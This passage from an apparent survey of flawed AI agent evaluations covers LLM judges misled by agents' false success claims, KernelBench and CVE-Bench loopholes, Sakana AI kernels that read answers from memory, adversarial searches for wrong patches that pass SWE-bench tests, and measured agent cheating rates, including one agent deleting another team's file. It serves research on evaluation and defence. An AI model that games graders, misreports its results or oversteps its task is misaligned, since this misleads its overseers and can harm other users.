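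A record of a run mixes evidence, such as screenshots, with the agent's claims about what it did, and a judge can mistake the claims for evidence. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al.) describes an agent that had to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The GPT-4o judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the run. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the cart. It reported only that it had found the product, yet the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

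Showing a GPT-4o mini judge the final page made its passes only slightly more accurate. With neither a screenshot nor a text version of the page, 60.7% of its passes were correct. A screenshot raised this to 64.5%, but adding the text version as well lowered it to 62.1%.

Xue and colleagues attribute many of the wrong passes from WebVoyager's judge to false claims in agents' final messages. In one task, an agent had to find Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, and its final message presented cars in Wisconsin and California as being near Kentwood. WebVoyager's judge, which is given these messages, agreed with people on 73.9% of runs, compared with 83.6% for WebJudge using the same model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages, because WebVoyager's judge also isn't given the list of actions.

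Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested the effect of confident language more directly, with five models judging 295 runs from τ²-bench. Advani paired failed runs in which the agent admitted failure with failed runs in which it claimed success. The judges gave the run with the admission the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs. In a preliminary experiment, rewriting the admissions in a confident style changed about 20% to 25% of the verdicts.

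Confident endings can't fully explain why judges accept failed work. Removing the last message only modestly improved the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave a false claim of success a higher failure score than a real success in 64% of pairs, up from 58%. Guessing would give 50%. Supplying the full task specification did no better. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the labels, because Advani treated the state check's result as correct and the airline answer keys contained many errors.

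### Wrong passes on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, from five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs, and two annotators agreed on 89.3% of a subset. Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges and reported their precision, the share of runs a judge passed that had actually succeeded. Precision ranged from 52.5% to 69.8%, so each judge was wrong about 30% to 48% of the runs it passed. The paper's statement that "30% of trajectories are erroneously marked as successful" refers to runs the judge passed, not to all runs. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, reached 94.6% on WorkArena's simple office tasks but 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images.

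The two papers also give enough detail about the WebArena runs to work out the false-positive rates. The experts judged 119 of these 310 runs successful.

| Grader | Passes | Wrong passes | Wrong share of passes | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge of Lù and colleagues | 151 | 45 | 29.8% | 23.6% | 10.9% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 135 | 37 | 27.4% | 19.4% | 17.6% |
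| WebJudge with o4-mini | 85 | 16 | 18.8% | 8.4% | 42.0% |
| WebArena's own rules | 81 | 17 | 21.0% | 8.9% | 46.2% |

The strictest judge wrongly passed about as few runs as WebArena's rules did, and it rejected almost as many successful runs. Microsoft's researchers reviewed 30 *AgentRewardBench* runs that the experts had labelled successful and, using their own guidelines, considered 8 of them failures. Under those guidelines, the judges' precision would probably be even lower.

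Xue and colleagues built a second large collection, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They ran six agents on it, and at least two people labelled every run. The paper reports how often WebJudge agreed with these labels and what score it gave each agent. Together the two figures determine the number of wrong passes:

wrong passes = ½ × (disagreements + judge's passes − human passes).

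WebJudge with o4-mini disagreed with human graders on 44 of 300 runs by an agent called SeeAct. It passed 21 runs that the humans failed and failed 23 that they passed. These errors nearly cancelled, so SeeAct's score was off by less than one percentage point (90 passes instead of 92). Across all six agents, about 15% of this judge's passes were wrong, and its false-positive rate was about 9%. With GPT-4o instead of o4-mini, the figures were about 26% and 20%.

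### Newer judges reject more

*The Art of Building Verifiers* tested judges on two further sets of human-labelled runs, both from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. The table gives the judges' false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Judge and model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
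| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Replacing the older model with GPT-5.2 greatly reduced false positives but made both older judges reject more correct work. The Universal Verifier has the lowest false-positive rates, and most of its errors on successful runs result from caution. Its result on the 106 runs is more reliable, because its developers used the other set to refine its design.

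Even a false-positive rate of 8% can make a large share of passes wrong when few runs succeed. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. The Universal Verifier would therefore have passed about 12 successful runs and 7 failed ones, so more than a third of its passes would have been wrong.

The 106 runs come from Online-Mind2Web, where WebJudge with o4-mini had a false-positive rate of about 9% in its developers' own study. On these runs the rate is 40%. The agent, annotators and guidelines differ between the two studies, so neither number is a fixed property of the judge. In the Microsoft study, annotators also changed 16.6% of their outcome labels after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. They had evidently missed some failures, though a few may have deferred to the verifier.

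Three other papers from 2026 also found fairly strict judges. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* reports a precision of 86.8% on 1,409 desktop, phone and web runs, about half of them successful, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of roughly 13%. In *CUA-Universe*, people reviewed 480 runs that a judge had accepted as training data and found 475 complete successes and 5 partial ones. They also reviewed 480 rejected runs and found 25 complete successes. In *StructAgent*, a WebJudge-style judge wrongly accepted 7 of 150 runs and wrongly rejected 14.

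This strictness comes partly from the prompts. WebJudge's prompt requires filters to match the task exactly, so an agent fails if it sets a narrower price range than the user requested. Another cause is that some changes never appear in screenshots, which *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists as one reason for wrong rejections. Typical wrong passes in that paper include final screens that only resemble the correct one, half-finished tasks and overlooked conditions such as "cheapest".

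A judge can reject so much that its verdicts are almost useless. *PROBE* (2026) used a judge to find policy violations by agents. Human annotators found no violation in 165 of 207 cases, but the judge flagged 121 of those 165. The paper calls these errors false positives because it counts a violation as a positive. For a grader of success, they would be false negatives, meaning correct runs that it rejected.

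### Judging single answers

The next measurements are of judges grading single answers to questions rather than agent runs. Judges of agent runs may have the same weaknesses, but the measured rates don't apply to them.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, in which a language-model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, had the opposite bias to the judge, passing only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

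A judge can pass a larger share of wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. In another study from the survey, a judge without a reference answer passed 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one, probably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible.

Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested near-empty replies chosen because they tend to trigger approval. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These rates come from a deliberate attack, so they don't show how often judges accept ordinary wrong answers. An agent benchmark can have the same weakness, as WebArena did when its judge accepted empty replies to "N/A" tasks.

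Training judges on cut-off answers labelled as wrong reduced acceptance of the known triggers to about 0.1%, but this may not protect a judge against new triggers. In a separate study, judges retrained on one set of triggers still accepted 8.75% to 31% of replies containing triggers found in a new search.

### Asking several judges

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two judges each independently pass 20% of wrong runs, and a run must satisfy both, only 4% of wrong runs pass. If the judges always make the same mistakes, 20% still pass.

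Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They estimate that the ten provide as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This fits the standard formula for *n* equally correlated votes with correlation *ρ*:

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten votes with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.21, which is less than five. The correlation was even higher among the accurate frontier models, including those from different companies.

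*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the votes of nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Using more than five judges brought almost no benefit, and reweighting the votes could not make up for the shared errors. The judges were tested on whether one sentence follows from another, so the numbers might differ for agent runs. Errors could well be more correlated there, since judges that receive the same screenshots also lack the same evidence.

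A small panel can still reduce wrong passes. If the correlation of 0.21 applied to the two judges in the example, both would pass 7.4% of wrong runs, compared with 20% for a single judge. But if each also rejected 30% of correct runs, with the same correlation, requiring both to pass a run would reject 47% of correct runs. A panel that decides by majority, like *Surfer 2*'s, rejects fewer correct runs than one that requires unanimity, but passes more wrong ones.

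### Letting the judge investigate

A judge with tools can look for evidence instead of relying on what a developer selected. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026) is an agent that opens the files produced by the agent being graded, views images and goes back through the run to check suspicious passages.

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested how much such freedom helps. They asked people to record themselves carrying out pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong task. In one case the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the file as requested.

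The main test has 528 items that were difficult for three other models. Some judges received the whole recording at once, while others could search it with tools.

| Judge | False positives, whole recording | False positives, with tools | False negatives, whole recording | False negatives, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 10.0% | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3% | 10.3% | 30.0% | 34.4% |
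| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.8% | 28.9% | 14.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 34.6% | 6.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 68.1% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 24.6% | not tested | 23.3% |

These rates are upper limits because the scoring counts a missing or unreadable verdict as an error. Tools lowered the false-positive rate for six of the eight models tested both with and without them. The paper describes tools as harmful to Qwen 3.6 27B, but that model's overall accuracy fell only because it rejected more correct work. With tools, GPT-5.5 accepted less failed work and rejected less correct work. Opus 4.7 passed a recording in which someone posted a project update to a company's all-staff channel, contrary to the instruction, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

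The tools in *AgentHorizon* search a recording, so they can't reveal anything the recording doesn't contain, but inspecting the finished environment could. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a hand-written program that reads the application's state, using the same checklist for both. The program's verdicts matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, and the judge's matched on 95. The judge often saw only a small part of a terminal's output and had to infer the rest.

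*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a judge this kind of access and reports that the judge is more accurate when it can interact with the environment. Accuracy combines wrong passes and wrong rejections, so the size of any drop in false positives is uncertain. The environment must also still exist, or be reproducible, when the judge inspects it. *VeriCUA* (2026) recreates it by replaying the agent's actions from a saved starting point, and its tests include only runs that had the same outcome in six replays. Replaying actions is feasible for a simulated desktop, but a live website may change before the judge inspects it.

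## Checks with narrow inputs or indirect evidence in GPU-kernel and security tasks

A grader that checks the real result can still pass failed work if the check can't distinguish success from failure. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in two benchmarks whose checks ran as designed. KernelBench tested generated GPU kernels on too narrow a range of inputs, and CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, accepted indirect signs that an attack had succeeded.

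### How KernelBench grades a kernel

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, where thousands of threads work on different parts of the data at once. *KernelBench* (2025) has 250 tasks. Each supplies code written with PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and asks for a kernel that computes the same thing faster. The grader runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and passes the kernel if every number it returns satisfies

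|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|.

The benchmark also reports how much faster the passing kernels are than PyTorch, so a wrong pass can also produce a false speed record.

KernelBench's developers point out that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, and they defend testing on five sets of inputs as a good trade-off between catching errors and saving time. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), which covers several kinds of processor, kept the five sets and KernelBench's tolerance because 5 tests usually give the same verdict as 100. That agreement shows that the verdict rarely depends on which five sets are drawn, but even 100 tests would miss a fault that inputs of this kind never expose.

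### What the random inputs leave untested

KernelBench tests GPU kernels on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that it varied only the numbers, not the tensors' shapes or memory layouts.

The input's shape matters because kernels split their data into blocks. Suppose a kernel handles 256 numbers at a time and has no code for a leftover part. It works correctly on 1,024 numbers, but on 1,000 it leaves the last 232 unprocessed. Layout matters because PyTorch can transpose a matrix without moving any numbers, by reading them in a different order. A kernel that reads the memory straight through will mix up the rows and columns of such a matrix.

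The kernel that Zhu and colleagues print as faulty is a less convincing example. They write that it reads uninitialised memory when there are more threads than numbers to add. But in the code, every thread first stores a subtotal, which is zero if the thread has nothing to add, so the result should be correct unless the code that launches the kernel reserves too little memory.

Varying a test's inputs doesn't help if they all fall in a range where a wrong kernel gives the right output. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input lies between 0 and 1, ReLU changes nothing, so a kernel that returns its input unchanged will pass. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote such a kernel. The kernel checked whether the input had the benchmark's shape, returned it unchanged, and was credited with a 374-fold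 speedup.

Two other tasks have outputs that don't depend on the random inputs:

- One task subtracts 2 from each number and then applies ReLU. For inputs between 0 and 1 the answer is always zero, so a kernel that always returns zero passes, although it would be wrong for an input of 3.
- Another applies softmax, which turns *n* numbers into positive ones that add up to 1, and then takes their mean. The answer is 1/*n* for any input. A kernel that returns this constant is correct, but it doesn't show that the model can write a softmax kernel, so the fault is in the task rather than the grader.

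The tolerance can also let a kernel pass without doing the computation. By the formula above, an output of zero passes wherever the reference is below about 0.0101. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a softmax task over 393,216 numbers, where the average correct output is 0.0000025. A kernel that returns only zeros passes every trial. With inputs between 0 and 1, such a kernel would pass on as few as about 160 numbers.

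How easily a kernel can exploit the inputs depends on the version of the benchmark. Zhang et al. and Du et al. both describe inputs between 0 and 1. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the original developers, describes a normal distribution as the default. About half of those inputs are negative, so the ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged would fail.

### The 31-point overestimate

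Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on kernels that the Japanese company Sakana AI had published. They took three kernels for each of the single-operation tasks and had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, look for flaws and write a test for each flaw. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels. They conclude that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

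At least 31% of the grader's passes must have been wrong. The share would be 31% if the grader had passed every kernel, and 39% if it had passed 80% of them. These percentages may not hold for other kernels, because Sakana AI's system repeatedly selected the fastest kernels that passed, and skipping work makes a kernel faster.

Some of the 31 points may also come from kernels that do what the task asks. Zhang and colleagues keep the shapes fixed in their own tests because engineers legitimately write kernels for one shape. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) likewise says fixed shapes represent some real uses but not all. A kernel that fails on other shapes is wrong only if the task calls for a general one. Zhu and colleagues don't separate kernels that fail only on other shapes from kernels that compute wrong values at the original shape.

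### What happened to Sakana AI's speedups

Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its system made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported gains of up to 381 times, though the median over all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the claimed gains. The company soon admitted that its system had, in a number of cases, exploited memory in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). KernelBench ran the reference first, in the same process, so a kernel could read the correct answer from memory instead of computing it.

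The company apologised and promised a revision. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) got an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. On their own stricter benchmark, the best kernels were about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

### How later kernel tests changed

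METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks, including those whose outputs hardly depended on the input or were too small for the tolerance. Scaling Intelligence Lab instead repaired most of the faulty tasks and added a wider choice of random distributions, which developers have to switch on. The lab also recommends comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware's limits. On an H100 processor, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, so a kernel that appears to finish sooner can't have done the work.

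The revised Sakana AI paper introduced robust-kbench, which varies the input shapes and initial settings and also tests the backward pass, the calculation used to train a network. KernelBench-Verified instead keeps the shapes, multiplies the original inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and tightens the tolerance to 0.001. With these tests and a faster PyTorch baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times. Most of that drop comes from the faster baseline, so it is weak evidence of how many kernels were wrong.

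Du and colleagues measured how much such repairs achieve. They made small changes to correct kernels and kept 7,384 faulty versions after finding a valid input that exposed the fault in each. KernelBench's own check passed 1,248 of them, a false-positive rate of 16.9%. The rate varied greatly by type of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adds instead of subtracting | 8.7% |
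| Indexing | Confuses rows with columns | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Picks the wrong one of two tied values | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skips a partly filled last block | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads don't wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | Stores results in a less precise format | 78.6% |

The faults are artificial, so 16.9% is not an estimate for kernels that models write. The comparison between checks is more informative. On a slightly larger set of faults, KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more than the original check. The new inputs accounted for 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance for 4.5. Multiplying the inputs by a constant can't expose a fault that appears only at other input shapes.

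Testing with the most extreme inputs possible can reject correct kernels. Two correct kernels may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, and very large inputs of mixed sign can magnify that difference beyond the tolerance. Du and colleagues' reconstruction of an earlier proposal for testing with extreme inputs rejected correct kernels 107 times. They got better results by choosing inputs for each task based on which faults those inputs expose. Two such inputs caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults not used in choosing them, compared with 83.1% for the five random sets.

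Several tools test a wider range of conditions. *AutoKernel* (2026) uses 8 to 10 input configurations and awkward sizes such as 1,023. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reruns each new best kernel on extreme values and on sizes the benchmark never uses, and 1.8% of these kernels failed. *RESOLVE* (2026) draws inputs from ten families of distributions and compares the whole memory after each run, not just the output.

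*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports a much higher figure, using a much stricter check. KernelBench's check accepted 2,472 of 2,638 kernels, and the paper's verifier rejected 1,487 of those, or 60%. It rejected 958 of them for reasons unrelated to the tolerance. One rejected kernel returned "not a number" when given an ordinary input of one million, which is plainly a fault. Another reused the same memory for its output on every call, which matters only if a program still needs the earlier result. The full 60% therefore counts as wrong passes only for users who need everything the verifier requires.

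### Traces of an attack in CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can exploit 40 severe vulnerabilities in real web applications. Each task runs an application in an isolated environment and includes a reference exploit. The grader passes a run if the agent achieves one of several listed outcomes, such as making the application unavailable. For two kinds of attack, the grader relied on a sign that can appear without the intended effect.

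The first involves getting information out of a database that doesn't display it. An attacker can sometimes infer the contents by making the database pause when a guess is right and timing the reply. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command. But the log includes everything in a request, even commands the database doesn't carry out. An agent could therefore pass by including the command anywhere in a request, without causing a pause or learning anything about the data.

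In the other attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had been contacted. Since the agent was on the same network, it could contact the server itself without attacking the application. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents consistently passed this check in trial runs. They fixed it by making the server refuse outside requests.

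Zhu and colleagues report that the log check led to an overestimate of 32.5%, and that success rates fell by 10% after they fixed the server. They round the first figure to 33% "in absolute terms" in their introduction, so it is in percentage points and equals 13 of the 40 tasks. They don't say whether the 10% is also in percentage points, but it probably is, since that would be exactly four tasks.

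*CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on a hacking agent, lists 12.5% as the highest of the scores first published for CVE-Bench. A score can't be inflated by more than its own value, so the 32.5-point inflation must come from other agents or another version of the grader. It shows how much the flaw can add to scores when agents trigger it often.

Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench includes the repairs. Version 2.1 also replaced one of the listed outcomes, uploading a file to the server, with running code on the server, which is more direct evidence because an uploaded file may never run. Scores from before the repairs can still cause confusion. *CyberEvolver* lists a February 2026 result of 90.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0.

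### More direct evidence

A grader that checks a proxy for success passes any submission that produces the proxy, even if the agent hasn't done the task. More direct evidence is hard to produce without doing the task.

| Task | What the grader observed | How a failed attempt could produce it | More direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a correct kernel | Matching outputs on narrow random inputs | Skip work that those inputs don't require | Matching outputs on inputs chosen to expose omissions, at every shape the task covers |
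| Extract data from a database | A pause command in the log | Send the command without making it run | A random secret, placed in the database for that run, in the agent's answer |
| Make an application contact a forbidden server | Any contact with the server | Contact the server directly | A contact that only the application could have made |

The evidence for the security tasks can be nearly conclusive, since an agent is very unlikely to guess a long random secret. But this holds only if the agent can't find the secret anywhere else.

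In defensive security tasks, a failed attack alone doesn't prove a good repair, because an agent could block the attack by deleting the feature that contains the vulnerability. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents have to find and repair vulnerabilities inserted into 250 real projects. To rule out such repairs, the grader checks both that the attack no longer works and that the software still does its job.

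## How many tasks accept a wrong solution when someone searches for one

Most of the audits so far counted wrong passes in ordinary runs. To find the share of exposed tasks, auditors deliberately search for wrong outputs that pass, and the two measures can differ widely. For example, a task's tests might accept a patch that handles only the example they contain. If every agent that attempts the task writes a general fix, ordinary runs will show no wrong passes even though the task is exposed.

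### Rajan's search on SWE-bench Verified

Rajan published a search of this kind in June 2026 and revised it in November. It covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

1. A language model, the attacker, writes several patches meant to pass a task's tests without fixing the issue. After a failed round, it sees why its patches failed and tries again.
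2. SWE-bench's own grader runs each patch.
3. A program compares each passing patch with the reference solution, first as text and then by running both on inputs that a language model has chosen.
4. The task counts as exposed if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference solution.

Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, found a wrong patch that the grader accepted for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, did so for 57.8% of the tasks on average over three runs. Both figures depend on what counts as a wrong patch.

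| What the passing patch must also do | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (the rule in the June version) | 28.6% | – |
| Differ from the reference solution on some input | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| Look like a hack to a person who reads it | 16.3% | – |
| Differ on an input that the issue states | 8.2% | 21.8% |

A patch that differs on some input may still be a legitimate fix, and no person read the 179 differing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote. So 21.8% is the safer figure for the stronger attacker, although it leaves out patches that break a requirement the issue only implies.

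Sonnet 5.5 also had 30 lines of the reference solution in its prompt, which an agent in an ordinary run doesn't get. Without them it exposed 32.0% of the tasks. Repeating the search raised the number of exposed tasks from 28 after the first run to 35 after three, which is 71% of the sample.

The June version reported 28.5% (14 of 49 tasks, rounded down) because it counted a patch as wrong if the attacker had meant it to be wrong and it passed the tests. But 7 of the 25 passing patches were correct. Five made the same changes as the reference solution, and two did the same thing with different code. On three tasks no other patch had passed, so Rajan removed those tasks, leaving 11.

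When Sonnet 5.5 was asked for wrong patches and could not see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing patches still reproduced that solution. Rajan suggests that the model may remember solutions from the benchmark, or that the correct fix is sometimes the shortest way to pass.

### Do models score higher on exposed tasks?

If weak tests raise scores, models should do better on the exposed tasks. Rajan checked this against the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On average, they passed the 28 exposed tasks from Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that human annotators had rated equally difficult. (The June version's exposed share was also 28.6%, by coincidence.) The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions, and random selections of comparable tasks produced a gap that large at most once in 2,000 draws.

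Most of this gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass rather than weak tests, because the attacker can expose a task only by writing a patch that passes. Sonnet 5.5 got at least one patch through, right or wrong, on 32 tasks, including all 28 exposed tasks. The gap between those 32 tasks and the rest is 27.1 points, nearly as large. When Rajan drew random selections that also matched the exposed tasks on whether Sonnet 5.5 got a patch through, they reached the observed gap 9% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

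That comparison is weak evidence either way, since only four of the 32 passable tasks were not exposed. Pooling the three runs gives somewhat stronger evidence. The 29 tasks exposed in at least two runs had a gap of 30.9 points, and matched random selections had a gap at least that large only 1.4% of the time. Rajan concludes that weak tests raise scores slightly. The gap was 5.9 points for the 14 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exposed without seeing the reference solution.

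The June version made a stronger claim, though its data were weaker. It reported a gap of 14.1 points, positive for 123 of the 134 submissions, and put the odds of a chance result below one in a million. But all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks are easier, almost every submission will do better on them, so the agreement among submissions is not independent evidence. Random selections of tasks produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three tasks with correct fixes cut the gap to 7.6 points.

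### Other programming and terminal tasks

In November Rajan also had Sonnet 5.5 attack four benchmarks released in 2026. The model generally got two attempts at each task, one with only the information an agent would have and one where it could see the tests. A passing attack counted only if it failed an extra check that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks exposed | Faults in the exposed tasks |
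|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 | Tests cover only a few examples |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 | Tests leave required conditions unchecked |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 | Answer within the agent's reach; agent can weaken the check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 | Predictable test data |

On another 35 of the SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks, an attack passed but Rajan's checks couldn't show whether the patch was wrong, so the true share for that attacker could be anywhere from 23% to 58%.

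A task can accept a wrong solution even when an attack like this fails to find one. Rajan's review of real DeepSWE patches left out the nine tasks the attack had exposed, and it confirmed 12 wrong patches across eight other tasks. Together, that makes 17 of 112 tasks, or 15%, nearly twice the share found by the attack alone.

Rajan found more gaps in the graders by corrupting correct answers. For 40 of the scientific tasks, a program altered the reference solution's output in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted the result. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, mostly because their tolerances were too wide. None of Sonnet 5.5's attacks had got past these five. An attacker looks for an easier way to pass, and can't add noise to a correct answer without having one.

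The largest count comes from terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands, for instance to install or configure software. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,968 such tasks from five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were given each task's description and told to look for shortcuts, but couldn't read the grader's code. They got wrong solutions accepted on 323 tasks, or 16%. In the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count was 13 of 89. Two recurring faults were answers stored where the agent could read them and graders that relied on programs the agent could replace.

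As in Rajan's audit, many of the supposed attacks were real solutions. A language-model judge read the 4,848 passing runs and classed a quarter of them as legitimate. Zhong and colleagues hand-checked the judge's work on the first 49 tasks it marked as exposed and found no mistakes. If anything, the 16% figure is probably too low.

### Faults that expose a whole benchmark

In the programming benchmarks above, each exposed task has its own gap, such as a missing test, but a fault in the software that runs the tests can expose every task at once. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that searches for both kinds of flaw. A coding agent studies a benchmark's code and constructs an attack, which may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

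BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one attack to cover them all. Across the ten benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. A few design faults account for the high scores.

| Design fault | Benchmarks where it was a main cause |
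|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE |
| Grader trusts results that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Answers are within the agent's reach | WebArena, MLE-Bench |
| Grader executes material that the agent supplies | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Text matching or scoring rules are too loose | WebArena, MLE-Bench |

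SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, didn't isolate its tests from the agent, so the agent could change them. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that can be made to accept a wrong solution is 22.4%, 57.8% or close to 100%, depending on the attacker and what it may attack. Rajan's attackers could only submit changes to the program, which the tests then checked. BenchJack could interfere with how the test results reached the grader, so the quality of the tests didn't matter. Better tests would lower Rajan's figures but barely change BenchJack's, because the fix for its attacks is to separate the agent's work from the grader.

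### How often agents take the opening

Attackers in these audits are told to cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from the same test of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

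The estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so the differences between neighbouring models mean little. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the list is far too large to be noise.

Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than getting a wrong solution accepted. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. A grader that measured only free space would pass that run, but under Gray Swan's definition it is cheating whether or not a grader passes it.

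How often agents cheat also depends on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six frontier models in a setup where agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A model that rarely cheats in one test could therefore cheat much more often in a benchmark whose instructions put more weight on passing.

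### From exposed tasks to a reported score

Wrong passes can occur only on exposed tasks, meaning tasks that accept some wrong output, so in principle the share of exposed tasks limits how much wrong passes can inflate a score. If the true share is *E* and every task gets the same number of runs, wrong passes can add at most *E* to the score. For example, if *E* is 10% and the reported score is 60%, the agent really succeeded in at least 50% of its runs.

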